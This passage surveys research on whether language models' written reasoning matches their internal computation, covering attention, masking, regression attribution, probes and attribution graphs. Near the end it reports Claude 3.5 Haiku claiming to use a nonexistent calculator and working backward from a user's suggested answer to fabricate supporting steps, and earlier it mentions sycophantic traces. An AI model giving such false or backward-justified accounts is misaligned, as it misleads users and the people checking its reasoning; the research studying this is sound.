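A sentence "appears" if the continuation contains one close to it in meaning. In a problem about the digits in page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of the sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. A sentence that added up all the 4s lowered the chance of a later recheck by 0.22. A written graph can't show this negative influence because it records only what a step builds on. The score also includes indirect effects through the sentences in between, so it doesn't isolate the effect along a single arrow of the graph.

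### Attention heads that return to a few sentences

The second measure uses attention weights. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the weights between the tokens of each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some, called "receiver heads", concentrated it on a few sentences. The researchers identified these heads by their high kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few values are far above the rest.

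The same heads tended to stand out in different problems. Their kurtosis in one half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their kurtosis in the other half. The heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between them, though the correlation between randomly chosen heads was 0.45. Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks, and very little to calculations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the measure to the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen and also found that many high-scoring sentences were plans or reflections on earlier steps.

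Attention weights don't show that a sentence had any effect, so Bogdan and colleagues also switched off attention heads. With all heads working, the model solved 64.1% of a set of 32 problems. Accuracy fell to 27.7% without the 512 heads with the highest kurtosis (receiver heads), and to 37.3% without 512 other heads from the same layers. When only 256 heads were switched off, accuracy was 48.8% without receiver heads and 52.7% without the others. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but the experiment had to disable over a quarter of the model's heads to show this. It also doesn't test whether the sentences receiver heads attend to are the ones later steps depend on.

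Attention can agree well with human judgement when the task is simpler. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), three doctoral students marked which sentences in short stories settled questions about what the characters believed. In 89 of 100 cases, the three story sentences that received the most attention in the last layer included all the marked sentences or, if more than three were marked, consisted only of marked ones. But these sentences were part of the question, and finding the relevant facts in a story is different from tracking which of 144 reasoning steps led to which.

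### Masking one sentence

For the third measure, Bogdan and colleagues hid one sentence from all later tokens by suppressing attention to it, kept the text fixed, and recorded how the model's predictions changed at every later token:

score(i → j) = average over the tokens t in sentence j of log D(p_t, p′_t)

D is again the KL divergence, p_t is the model's normal probability distribution for token t, and p′_t is the distribution with sentence i hidden. Because the text stays fixed, hiding sentence i doesn't change what is written between it and token t. It can still affect p′_t through the activations of the sentences in between, since their tokens also lose access to sentence i.

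In the base-16 problem, the resulting graph resembled the structure a reader would see in the text. One of the strongest arrows runs from the sentence expressing doubt about the answer of 20 to the sentence giving 19 instead, and another runs from that second sentence to the question of why the two answers differ. Other arrows link the number's decimal value to the sentences that recheck it. However, this is only one trace, and the researchers interpreted the arrows after seeing them.

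Averaging over tokens can obscure a real dependency. Suppose we hide "6 × 20 = 120" and look at "120 + 67 = 187". The model may no longer predict 120 at the start of the equation, but once the fixed text supplies it, everything after it is as easy to predict as before. The dependency therefore shows up at only one token. Taking logarithms before averaging makes this worse, because a sentence with divergences of 1 and 0.0001 at its two tokens gets the same score as one with 0.01 at both.

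The three measures agree only weakly. These are average rank correlations within a trace:

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Masking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Masking and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head attention and masking | 0.19 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlation between masking and resampling substantial, given that the two methods capture partly different effects and resampling is noisy. It was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But two measures that both fell with the distance between sentences would correlate even if they had nothing else in common. The blog post *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a partial replication on court cases, found little overlap between the measures, but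 it used different models for different measures, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

### Fitting a model to many removals

When a trace gives the number 120 in two places, hiding sentences one at a time can miss both dependencies, because the model can still read the number in the other place. Such redundancy may be common in sound reasoning. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) looked for single sentences with a large effect on the answer. It found at least one in 87% of traces that wrongly agreed with the user, but in only 13% of correct traces, and concluded that correct reasoning is spread over several steps that reinforce each other.

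Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a method called AttriCoT that can combine the results of many different removals. It divides the question, the trace and the final answer into units, usually paragraphs, and deletes units from the text instead of masking them. It then measures the probability of the exact words that the model originally wrote. A structural causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each variable depends on earlier ones, describes the results:

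average log-probability of unit t = γ_t + Σ α_st × (1 if question unit s is present) + Σ β_rt × (1 if earlier output unit r is present) + error

The coefficient β_rt is the strength of the arrow from unit r to unit t, and α_st is the strength of an arrow from the question to unit t. AttriCoT estimates both by linear regression. One run of the network on each altered text scores all the units after the deletion, so the compute grows in proportion to the number of units. Resampling, by contrast, requires the model to write hundreds of new continuations.

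By default, AttriCoT deletes each unit once and differs from one-at-a-time removal only in the score it uses. There are just enough distinct observations to determine the coefficients, and Wei and colleagues used no penalty to shrink them, so each coefficient is the drop in log-probability when that unit is missing.

The benefit of the regression comes from deleting units together. Suppose either of two statements of "120" is enough for the next equation, and deleting both lowers that equation's log-probability by 6. Removing one statement at a time gives each a score of 0. If these are the only two units and we fit the regression to all four combinations of present and absent, each gets a score of 3. The regression still can't represent that either statement is enough, because it only adds up separate effects, but it no longer misses both.

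The extended version, AttriCoT-2x, also deletes random pairs of units, as many pairs as there are units. With 50 units, it tests about 50 of the 1,225 possible pairs, so any particular redundant pair has only a 4% chance of being tested. That may be why the extra deletions helped so little.

To evaluate a ranking, Wei and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked units together, up to 20% of those before the target, and measured how far the target's log-probability fell. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. They tested four models of 8 or 14 billion parameters on five datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. On GSM8K the results were:

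| Method | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT-2x | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| KL score of Bogdan and colleagues, no logarithm | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| The same, with logarithm | 183.3 | 169.5 | 116.1 | 98.5 |
| Best ranking by a prompted language model | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |

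AttriCoT scored 3–19% higher than the better version of the KL score here, and was ahead in nearly every other comparison. Part of this advantage is built in, because AttriCoT ranks units by how much removing them lowers the log-probability of the original words, and the evaluation measures the same quantity. The KL score counts any change in the model's predictions, including one that makes the original words more likely. The evaluation removes many units at once, so it also tests whether scores from single deletions still hold for groups. It doesn't test whether the arrows match those the text implies, and Wei and colleagues don't claim that it does.

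Their scores also show that a unit's influence on later ones falls steeply over the first few steps and then levels off into a long tail. The question's influence is strongest at the start of the trace, then weakens, and rises again from the middle onwards. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models return to the question at that point to check an answer they have reached.

### A graph of the text to compare with

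*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that the other two papers did not. It introduces a scheme for drawing the written graph of a long trace, including its plans, doubts and false starts. Each node is a sentence or part of one and has one of eight labels, such as "planning", "fact", "reasoning" or "reflection". Each arrow runs from an earlier node to a later one and has one of 14 labels. In the raspberry trace, an "infer" arrow would run from "6 × 20 = 120" to "120 + 67 = 187". An "execute" arrow links a plan to the step that carries it out, a "verify" arrow links a result to the decision to check it, and an "uncertain" arrow links a statement to a remark expressing doubt about it.

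Four authors annotated 31 traces by hand, with two people annotating each trace. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.89 for node labels and 0.92 for arrows, so people who know the scheme well can apply it consistently. Google's Gemini 3 models then annotated 1,260 more traces from five models, and people checked only part of this work. The best automatic annotation of arrows had an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false arrows, of 0.65 against the hand-drawn graphs. The score was 0.87 when people corrected the automatic graphs instead of drawing their own, but people are likely to accept plausible arrows that they wouldn't have drawn.

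The graphs help to interpret the text edits described earlier. In the traces of reasoning models, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no path to the final answer, mostly because the model had corrected the step or abandoned that approach. If an experimenter corrupts such a step and the answer stays the same, the result is consistent with the graph of the written steps. Scoring the test as if every step should affect the answer would wrongly count this result against the trace.

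To compare with the internal graph, Lee and colleagues computed Bogdan and colleagues' masking scores for QwQ-32B on AIME problems. They drew an arrow wherever the score exceeded a threshold, and varied the threshold to see how many annotated arrows they could recover and how many false ones came with them. The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that uses no information from the model and links each step to the one, two, three or more steps just before it. The result was the same for QwQ-32B on science questions and for Qwen2.5-32B on both sets.

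QwQ-32B's AIME traces have 456 nodes on average, or over 100,000 pairs, and with one or two arrows into each node, fewer than 1% of the pairs are connected. Most of those connections are short, so any score that falls with distance will do far better than random guessing. The nearest-predecessor rule is therefore a more useful baseline than chance. Compared with that rule, the masking scores contain little usable information about the written graph beyond how far apart two steps are.

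Lee and colleagues conclude that causal dependencies between steps "do not align" with the relations in the text. To rule out annotation errors, they examined 30 of the highest-scoring pairs that had no annotated arrow. The annotation was wrong in 23% of them, and in the rest the steps were either clearly unconnected or connected only through other steps. But an indirect connection is weak evidence of a mismatch, because masking also picks up effects that pass through the activations of steps in between. They also did not check annotated arrows with low scores, which are dependencies that appear in the text but that masking doesn't detect.

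### Three explanations for the mismatch

The network may compute its steps from different sources than the text implies. It might work out a number again from the question, or follow the wording of the last few sentences more than the logic of the argument. Rankings by prompted language models give this some support. Those models read the trace and listed the earlier units that seemed most important for each later one, and on GSM8K the best of their rankings scored only 43–71% as high as AttriCoT's. This suggests that a reader's sense of what is important is a poor guide to which deletions affect the model's predictions, although the prompted models may just be bad at the task, and the evaluation favours AttriCoT.

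The masking score may also be too inaccurate to detect a match that exists. It dilutes a dependency that appears at only one token, misses redundant dependencies, and agrees only weakly with resampling. Lee and colleagues say they used the version with the logarithm, which did worse than the plain version in all four models that Wei and colleagues tested on GSM8K. Neighbouring sentences also affect each other's wording, through pronouns, layout and phrasing, and the score doesn't distinguish this from a dependency on a result. Comparing only pairs of sentences the same distance apart would show whether connected steps score higher than unconnected ones, which the nearest-predecessor rule can't do. Researchers could also try the score on simple equations like those of Kudo and colleagues, where patching has already shown which written value the model reads. If it failed there, its failure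 on AIME would be weak evidence about QwQ-32B's reasoning.

The third explanation is that many arrows in the annotated graph don't represent one sentence being computed from another. A "support" arrow links two results that the model derived independently, such as an answer and a second calculation that confirms it. If the derivations are independent, hiding the first should have little effect on the second. A low masking score would then be consistent with the text, but the comparison counts it as a missed arrow.

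The rule for repeated statements causes a similar problem. When a trace restates an earlier result, annotators draw the "infer" arrow from the original statement, but Kudo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B mostly reads the most recent one. If QwQ-32B does the same, masking will show an arrow from the restatement. The comparison will then record one false arrow and one missed arrow, even though the model uses the number the text says it uses. More generally, *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) argues that several different texts can be faithful accounts of one internal graph, so a mismatch with one way of drawing the text's arrows does not necessarily mean that the text is wrong.

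The second and third explanations are enough to explain the result, so the result doesn't show that QwQ-32B's computation differs from its written derivations. A stricter comparison would use only "infer" arrows, treat all statements of the same result as one node, and hold distance constant. If masking worked on problems with known dependencies but did no better than the nearest-predecessor rule in this comparison, the case for a real difference would be much stronger.

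## Reading a reasoning graph from hidden states

Masking recovered the annotated graphs of QwQ-32B's traces no better than a rule that used no information from the model. Researchers can also look for a graph without disturbing the computation, by asking whether the hidden states contain information about which statement depends on which. They do this with linear probes. If the numbers in a hidden state are h₁, h₂, …, h_d, a linear probe multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

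prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

The researchers fit the probe's weights on examples where they know the right prediction, then test the probe on new examples. The language model doesn't change. They keep the probe simple because a more powerful predictor might work out the dependencies by itself, and its success would reveal little about the model.

Hewitt and Manning (2019) used probes of this kind to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. *From Chains to DAGs* (Zhong, He and Mesgarani, 2026; later renamed *LLMs Think with DAGs*) adapted the idea to reasoning.

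### Depth, distance and adjacency

Most of their problems come from ProofWriter, where each problem is a list of facts and rules with a known proof. In one of them, Fiona is cold, and the question is whether she is nice. The rules lead there in five steps:

- cold → green
- green → young
- green and young → smart
- smart → red
- green and red → nice

Each statement about Fiona is a node, and each use of a rule gives an arrow from every premise to the conclusion, which makes seven arrows. Zhong and colleagues describe such a graph by three properties. Write L(u, v) for the number of arrows on the longest directed path from u to v, and s for the final answer:

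- depth(v) = (the largest L(u, s) of any node u) − L(v, s)
- distance(u, v) = L(u, v) or L(v, u), whichever exists, and undefined if neither does
- adjacency(u, v) = 1 if an arrow joins u and v, and 0 otherwise

"Cold" has depth 0, "green" has depth 1 and "nice" has depth 5. An arrow joins "green" and "nice", but their distance is 4 because the longest path between them passes through "young", "smart" and "red". Zhong and colleagues use the longest path because Fiona must be both green and red to be nice, and getting from "green" to "red" takes three more steps.

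The vector for a statement is the average of the hidden states over its tokens at a chosen layer, when the model reads all the facts and rules followed by that one statement. Each statement gets a separate input, so its position in the text doesn't reveal its place in the proof. The depth probe is a weighted sum of the entries of this vector, z, trained to give the deeper of two statements the higher score when they are one level apart. The other two probes use the absolute differences between the vectors of two statements, |z_u − z_v|. One predicts the distance between the statements in the graph, and the other predicts the probability that an arrow joins them.

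A fixed procedure then turns the predictions into a graph:

1. Take the statement with the greatest predicted depth as the final answer.
2. Point every possible arrow from the shallower statement to the deeper one.
3. For each statement except the final answer, keep the outgoing arrow with the highest adjacency probability, and use the lower predicted distance to break ties.
4. Add any other arrow whose predicted distance is below one threshold and whose adjacency probability is above another. Separate examples determine the thresholds.

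In an example from Qwen3-14B, the procedure produced a jumble of arrows at layer 0. At layer 22, it recovered five of the six correct arrows and added few false ones.

Zhong and colleagues compared the probes with three baselines. When the model saw only the statement, without the facts and rules, the probes did much worse but still recovered some of the graph. A bag of words, which records the words in a text but not their order or context, did worse still. Probes trained on shuffled depths, distances and adjacencies recovered almost none of it. So the information isn't in the wording of the statements alone, and the probes aren't flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels.

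### What an ordering would recover

The procedure builds in part of the graph's structure. The statements come from the correct proof, so the probes only determine how they connect. Step 2 rules out cycles, and step 3 ensures that no statement goes unused, as in a proof.

A reconstruction can also score well with little information about individual arrows. In the ProofWriter test set, 5,425 of the 6,026 pairs of statements one level apart are directly connected. These connected pairs account for 82% of the arrows between statements up to five levels apart. A rule that used the exact depths and joined every pair one level apart would therefore have an F1 score of 0.86 on pairs up to five levels apart. In the Fiona example, it would find five of the seven arrows, missing only "green → smart" and "green → nice". The probes' depth estimates aren't exact, but a high score could still come mostly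 from a rough ordering of the statements.

Comparing connected and unconnected pairs at the same gap in depth would separate the two. Zhong and colleagues group pairs this way, but they rescale each group's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the layers. Their results therefore show which layers the probe does best at for each group, but not how well it does.

The probes may also recover part of the ordering from simple repetition in the input. "Fiona is cold" appears twice, once among the facts and once as the statement under test, while "Fiona is green" appears only as the statement under test. If the hidden states encode this repetition, a probe could use it to tell given facts from conclusions. None of the three baselines rules this out, because removing the facts also removes the repetition. Keeping the facts but scrambling the rules would be a better control. Repetition is at most a partial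 explanation, because it can't explain how the probes order conclusions relative to one another.

### Layers, model size and wrong answers

In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, recovery is best around layer 25 and declines slightly after that. Depth is easiest to read in earlier layers for shallow statements and in later layers for deep ones, as we might expect if the network works through the proof while processing the text. Arrows that span several levels also become readable in later layers than short ones.

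In the Qwen3 family, results improved with model size up to about 8 billion parameters, then levelled off. At 4 billion parameters, versions trained to follow instructions or to reason did only slightly better than the base model. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the structure comes mostly from the initial training on large amounts of text.

They then repeated the test while the model was writing its solution, stopping it at points from 0 to 8,192 tokens. In one version, they appended each statement of the proof to the partial solution and read the hidden states there. In another, they appended nothing and used the places where the model itself had mentioned a statement from the proof. The score stayed low and nearly flat in Qwen3-0.6B and rose a little in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. It started higher and kept rising in the models with 4 billion or more parameters. In Qwen3-14B, the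 score became higher for solutions that ended in a correct answer than for those that ended in a wrong one.

An earlier version of the paper compared the same outcomes by probing the problem without any generated text. It found only small differences, and the scores overlapped heavily. The later divergence may therefore come largely from the text. A correct solution, unlike a wrong one, states the steps of the proof, often with reasons, and the model can read them when it processes an appended statement. To find out how much the model itself contributes, an experimenter could have it read a correct solution by another model and see whether the score rises as much.

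The order of the text is also a problem when the probes read the model's own mentions. Solutions usually state premises before conclusions, so a probe that detected a token's position in the trace would predict depth fairly well.

### Whose graph the probes recover

The target graph always comes from a correct solution, not from the model's own trace. For ProofWriter, it is the official proof. For GSM8K, GPT-5 mini extracted a graph from each worked answer in the dataset. For TACO, a set of programming problems, a program derived the graph from a reference Python solution.

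This makes the score a poor measure of whether a trace matches the computation. If a model mistakenly concludes that Fiona isn't green, reasons from there, and writes down exactly that reasoning, its trace matches its computation, but the score is low because both differ from the proof. A model that represents the correct proof but writes an unrelated justification would score high. In TACO, even a correct program can differ from the reference if it uses another algorithm.

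So a high score shows that the hidden states carry information about the problem's structure. This is especially interesting in the test without generated text, because the list of facts and rules doesn't include the proof's intermediate conclusions. But a high score doesn't show whether the model follows the steps it writes. Testing that would require a graph drawn from the model's own trace, and the most informative cases would be wrong solutions, where that graph differs from the correct one.

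### Steering toward the correct graph

A probe reads hidden states without changing them, so its success can't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Zhong and colleagues therefore used the probes to change the hidden states. They stopped Qwen3-4B partway through a solution and found where it had last mentioned each statement of the correct proof. For the layer 21 hidden states at those places, they calculated the direction of change that would bring the predictions of all three probes closer to the correct graph. They took one small step in that direction, limited to a set fraction of the size of the hidden states. They then reran the model on the problem and the partial solution with this change in place, so that it could affect all later activations, and let the model continue. In some runs they repeated this at several points.

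The steering test used 121 solutions that had originally ended in a wrong answer, with three random seeds each, which makes 363 continuations. Without steering, 47 of them (13%) ended in the correct answer, because the model samples its words at random and sometimes recovers. With steering, 63 to 73 did (17–20%), depending on the settings. Steering had almost no effect on solutions that had originally been right.

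The gain is between 16 and 26 continuations. A gain of 16 could plausibly be chance, and even a gain of 26 leaves four-fifths of the wrong solutions uncorrected. If the effect is real, the directions that the probes found have some influence on the answer.

It is harder to say what kind of influence this is, because the appendix compares steering only with no steering, and not with a random change of the same size. Any disturbance might help a model that is heading for a wrong answer, especially on true-or-false questions like those in ProofWriter, where abandoning the wrong answer means giving the right one. The correct solutions hardly changed, which is some evidence against this explanation, since a disturbance should spoil some of them. But the model may have been more certain of its correct answers, and so harder to disturb.

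Steering may also give the model information about the solution. The experimenters calculate the change from the correct graph, which the model doesn't have, and apply it only to tokens that mention statements from the correct proof. If the change makes those tokens more prominent in later processing, the choice of tokens alone is a hint about which of its own statements the model should build on. The model could then reach the right answer even if it hadn't used any such graph before steering.

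A random change at the same places would still contain that hint, so a second control should put random changes at other statements. The best test would steer the model toward a different graph that leads to a different answer. If the model then gave that answer, the result would be comparable to that of an interchange intervention, and much more specific than a rise in correct answers.

### Information the network doesn't use

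*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a trace matches the computation, because its GSM8K graphs come from the model's own traces. It also includes a random control. Its main task is simpler. The model sees a small binary tree, in which each node branches into two, and must write the shortest path between given nodes. One probe estimates the depth of each node on the path, and another estimates the distance between two nodes.

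To test whether the network uses this information, they remove it. If P is the projection onto the directions that the probes use, they replace each hidden state x at one layer with

x′ = (I − P)x

This sets the hidden state's components along those directions to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In a 14-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model, removing six directions at layer 31 lowered accuracy on the tree task about as much as removing the six directions along which the trace's hidden states vary most.

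On GSM8K, a language model read each trace and judged which step depended on which. The probes' predictions correlated with these graphs, but not strongly. Dawes and colleagues then removed the distance probe's directions, or the same number of random ones:

| | Reasoning model, 14B | Chat model, 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with depth | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Correlation with distance | 0.29 | 0.26 |
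| Accuracy lost without the distance probe's directions | 5.5 points | 33.8 points |
| Accuracy lost without random directions | 2.8 points | 6.2 points |

A correlation of 0.29 means the probe accounts for about 8% of the variation in distance. Some of that 8% may reflect only the order of the steps, since later steps tend to be deeper and steps far apart in the text tend to be far apart in the graph. The shuffled labels that Dawes and colleagues use as a baseline would not reveal this. As with masking, the probes need a comparison with a rule that uses only the positions of the steps.

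The random control has a weakness too. On the tree task, the probes use only the ten directions along which the hidden states vary most, and these contain about 90% of the variation in most layers. Removing six directions from within that set therefore discards much more of the hidden state than removing six random ones, whatever the probe has learned. If the GSM8K probe works within a similar set, this could explain much of the gap in the table. The most variable directions are a fairer control, and the probe's directions did only about as well as those.

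Dawes and colleagues also report that when they let the probes use more than ten directions, the predictions improved, but removing the directions that the probes then used did less damage. The network had more information about the tree than it seemed to need at that layer. They conclude that what a probe can decode may differ from what affects behaviour.

When the model writes 187 in the raspberry problem, for example, attention may have brought in the 6 and the 20 along with the 120. A probe could then read all three, even if only the 120 contributed to the sum. Kudo and colleagues avoided this problem by following their probes with patches.

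When Dawes and colleagues removed the probe's directions, the model kept 52% of its correct answers to questions from the HiBench benchmark about the common ancestor of two nodes in a tree, compared with 73% when they removed random directions. But removing the probe's directions also turned some wrong answers into right ones, so overall accuracy changed little. Because an intervention that only removes information can correct a wrong answer, the corrected answers in the steering experiment by Zhong and colleagues don't prove that steering gave the model a better graph.

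### Graphs of the order of steps

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, also build graphs from hidden states, but without probes or a correct solution. They divide each trace into steps and average each step's hidden states at one layer. The k-means algorithm then groups similar averages into a fixed number of clusters, and each cluster is a node. For each question, they draw an arrow from each step's cluster to the next step's cluster.

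An arrow in this graph means that one step came right after another. Suppose a model first multiplies to find the number of raspberries in the clusters, then writes that there are 67 loose ones, then adds the two numbers. The graph has an arrow from the multiplication to the statement about loose raspberries, which doesn't depend on it, but no arrow from the multiplication to the addition, which needs its result. The graph records the order in which different kinds of hidden state occurred, so even a list of unrelated sentences would produce one.

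A route can also contain cycles, which Minegishi and colleagues count when a trace returns to a node after leaving it. In their example, a problem about reading speed, the model finishes its calculation, writes that it wants to verify it, and divides 8 pages by 20 minutes again. A graph of dependencies between written steps can't contain this cycle, because the second division would be a new node.

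They also measure the graph's diameter, which is the longest of the shortest routes between any two nodes linked by a route. An arrow's length is the distance between the centres of the two clusters it joins, so a large diameter means the trace passed through very different hidden states.

Models trained to reason, such as the R1-distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B, had reasoning graphs with more cycles and larger diameters than those of their base models. Harder tasks produced more cycles, and both measures generally grew with model size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter model was an exception, which Minegishi and colleagues connect with its habit of mixing languages. Models trained on s1, a collection of example solutions, had larger graphs than models trained on LIMO, a similar collection. The researchers suggest that such measurements could help developers choose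 training data.

These patterns are consistent with the traces themselves. Reasoning models go back and check their work, especially on hard problems. They also write more, and a trace with more steps than there are clusters must visit some cluster more than once. Comparing traces with the same number of steps would show how much the graphs add to a step count. It would not show whether one step used the result of another, because two traces that visit the same clusters in the same order have the same graph, even if their steps depend on different earlier steps.

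## Tracing the features that compute a step

An attribution graph is meant to show how a network produces a single token, such as the next number in a calculation. Probes and clusters of hidden states don't show this. If a model has written "120 + 67 =", the graph should show which earlier tokens led it to write 187, and through which internal features.

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describe the method in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, and in several cases compares a graph with what the model wrote.

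### Replacing the feed-forward networks

The feed-forward networks inside a transformer are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute called a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a dictionary of features, but it predicts a feed-forward network's output from that network's input rather than reconstructing the activation it receives, so it can replace the network.

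Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, then:

- a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)
- ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k≤ℓ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Here a_ℓ lists the strengths of the features at layer ℓ, and the JumpReLU function sets any strength below a threshold to zero. The sum ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's approximation of the true output, y_ℓ. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and y_ℓ and penalises active features, so that few are active at a time. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading texts in which it is active.

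The imitation is far from exact. Ameisen and colleagues put a transcoder in place of all the feed-forward networks of an 18-layer test model and compared its most likely next token with the original's. The two agreed on 50% of prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong, and those where it was at least 80% confident.)

To study a particular prompt, researchers correct the replacement model in two ways. They add an "error node" at each layer and token, which supplies the difference between the true output and the replacement's. They also hold the attention weights, and the factors that rescale activations between layers, at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

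### Following influence back from a token

Once attention is fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

a_s is the strength of the source feature, and w is the weight of its connection to the target feature on this prompt. The values of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. If a feature for "the sum ends in 5" receives 4 from one feature, 1 from another and −0.5 from an error node, its total input is 4.5.

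The procedure starts from the token the model wrote, finds the features that contributed to it, then the features that contributed to those, and continues back to the tokens of the text. The result is a graph in which arrows represent these contributions, and even a short prompt can produce millions of them. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and arrows that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. It typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, while the share of the model's behaviour that the graph explains falls by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows may remain, so researchers group features with similar roles by hand.

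One of these simplified graphs describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and another runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the first path, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then wrote "Sacramento". This swap is an interchange intervention on features instead of whole activations.

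### What the replacement model leaves unexplained

Error nodes have no incoming arrows and no interpretable content. If an important part of the computation passes through one, the trail ends there.

Attention is a more serious gap when comparing a graph with written steps. The graph shows what information attention moved between tokens, but not why the network attended to those tokens. In the raspberry problem, a graph might show that the network took 120 from the written step and did not multiply 6 by 20 again. It couldn't show what made the network attend to the written step, or whether it would have used the question if the step had been missing.

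The replacement model may also respond differently to a change than the original model does, even if their outputs match on the original prompt. Researchers therefore test the graph on the original model, usually by setting a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength and observing what else changes. The procedure fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph, and they don't test it. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's actual output the most important check.

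Readable feature labels don't establish that an explanation is correct. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For an attribution graph, an alternative might be that disturbing any equally strong group of features would change the answer in the same way.

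Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph contains parallel routes. One approximates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another uses only the last digits, with features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" leading to "the sum ends in 5". Together, these routes give 95. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a route of intermediate precision.

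After the model answered, the experimenters asked how it got the result. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same parallel routes as before and no step that carries a 1.

The interventions support the view that the routes are separate. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit route but left the estimate of 92 mostly intact, and the model wrote 98. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the estimate but left the last-digit route mostly intact. These results show which route affects which part of the answer, but they don't fully explain the arithmetic. Adding 9 to itself would explain why 98 ends in 8, but by the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model wrote 91.

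This case is limited evidence about chain of thought. The model wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have been part of the computation. If the model had written out the carrying first, it might have followed those steps. Also, a written step such as "36 + 59 = 95" implies only that 95 depends on 36 and 59, which agrees with the graph, and not that the model carried. Parallel routes inside a step therefore contradict a detailed description of the method, but not a written graph whose nodes are whole steps.

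Explanations given after the fact can also be correct. In another case, the model read a description of a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. It then explained that the symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph contained preeclampsia features that led to the suggestion, although the word had not yet appeared. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the bile-duct and gallbladder disorders it had also represented. The stated reason left out much of the computation but included an intermediate result that the answer depended on.

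### Real, invented and backward working

Lindsey and colleagues also examined three harder calculations in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its working before the answer:

| Calculation | What the model wrote | What the graph contained |
|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | A calculation of the square root | A route that computes the square root of 64 |
| cos(23423) | That it had used a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
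| cos(23423), with a suggested final answer of 4 | A calculation of the cosine, then multiplication by 5 | A route that divides the suggested 4 by 5 |

The second trace is false regardless of the graph, because the model had no calculator. Judging by the graph, the model probably guessed the number, though Lindsey and colleagues note that it could have done a calculation in the parts they couldn't see.

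In the third case, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model had to find the cosine and multiply it by 5, and it wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the written graph, an arrow runs from 0.8 to the final 4, but in the attribution graph the dependency runs the other way, with the suggested 4 helping to produce the 0.8. A reader couldn't have found this by checking the number alone, because if the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8.

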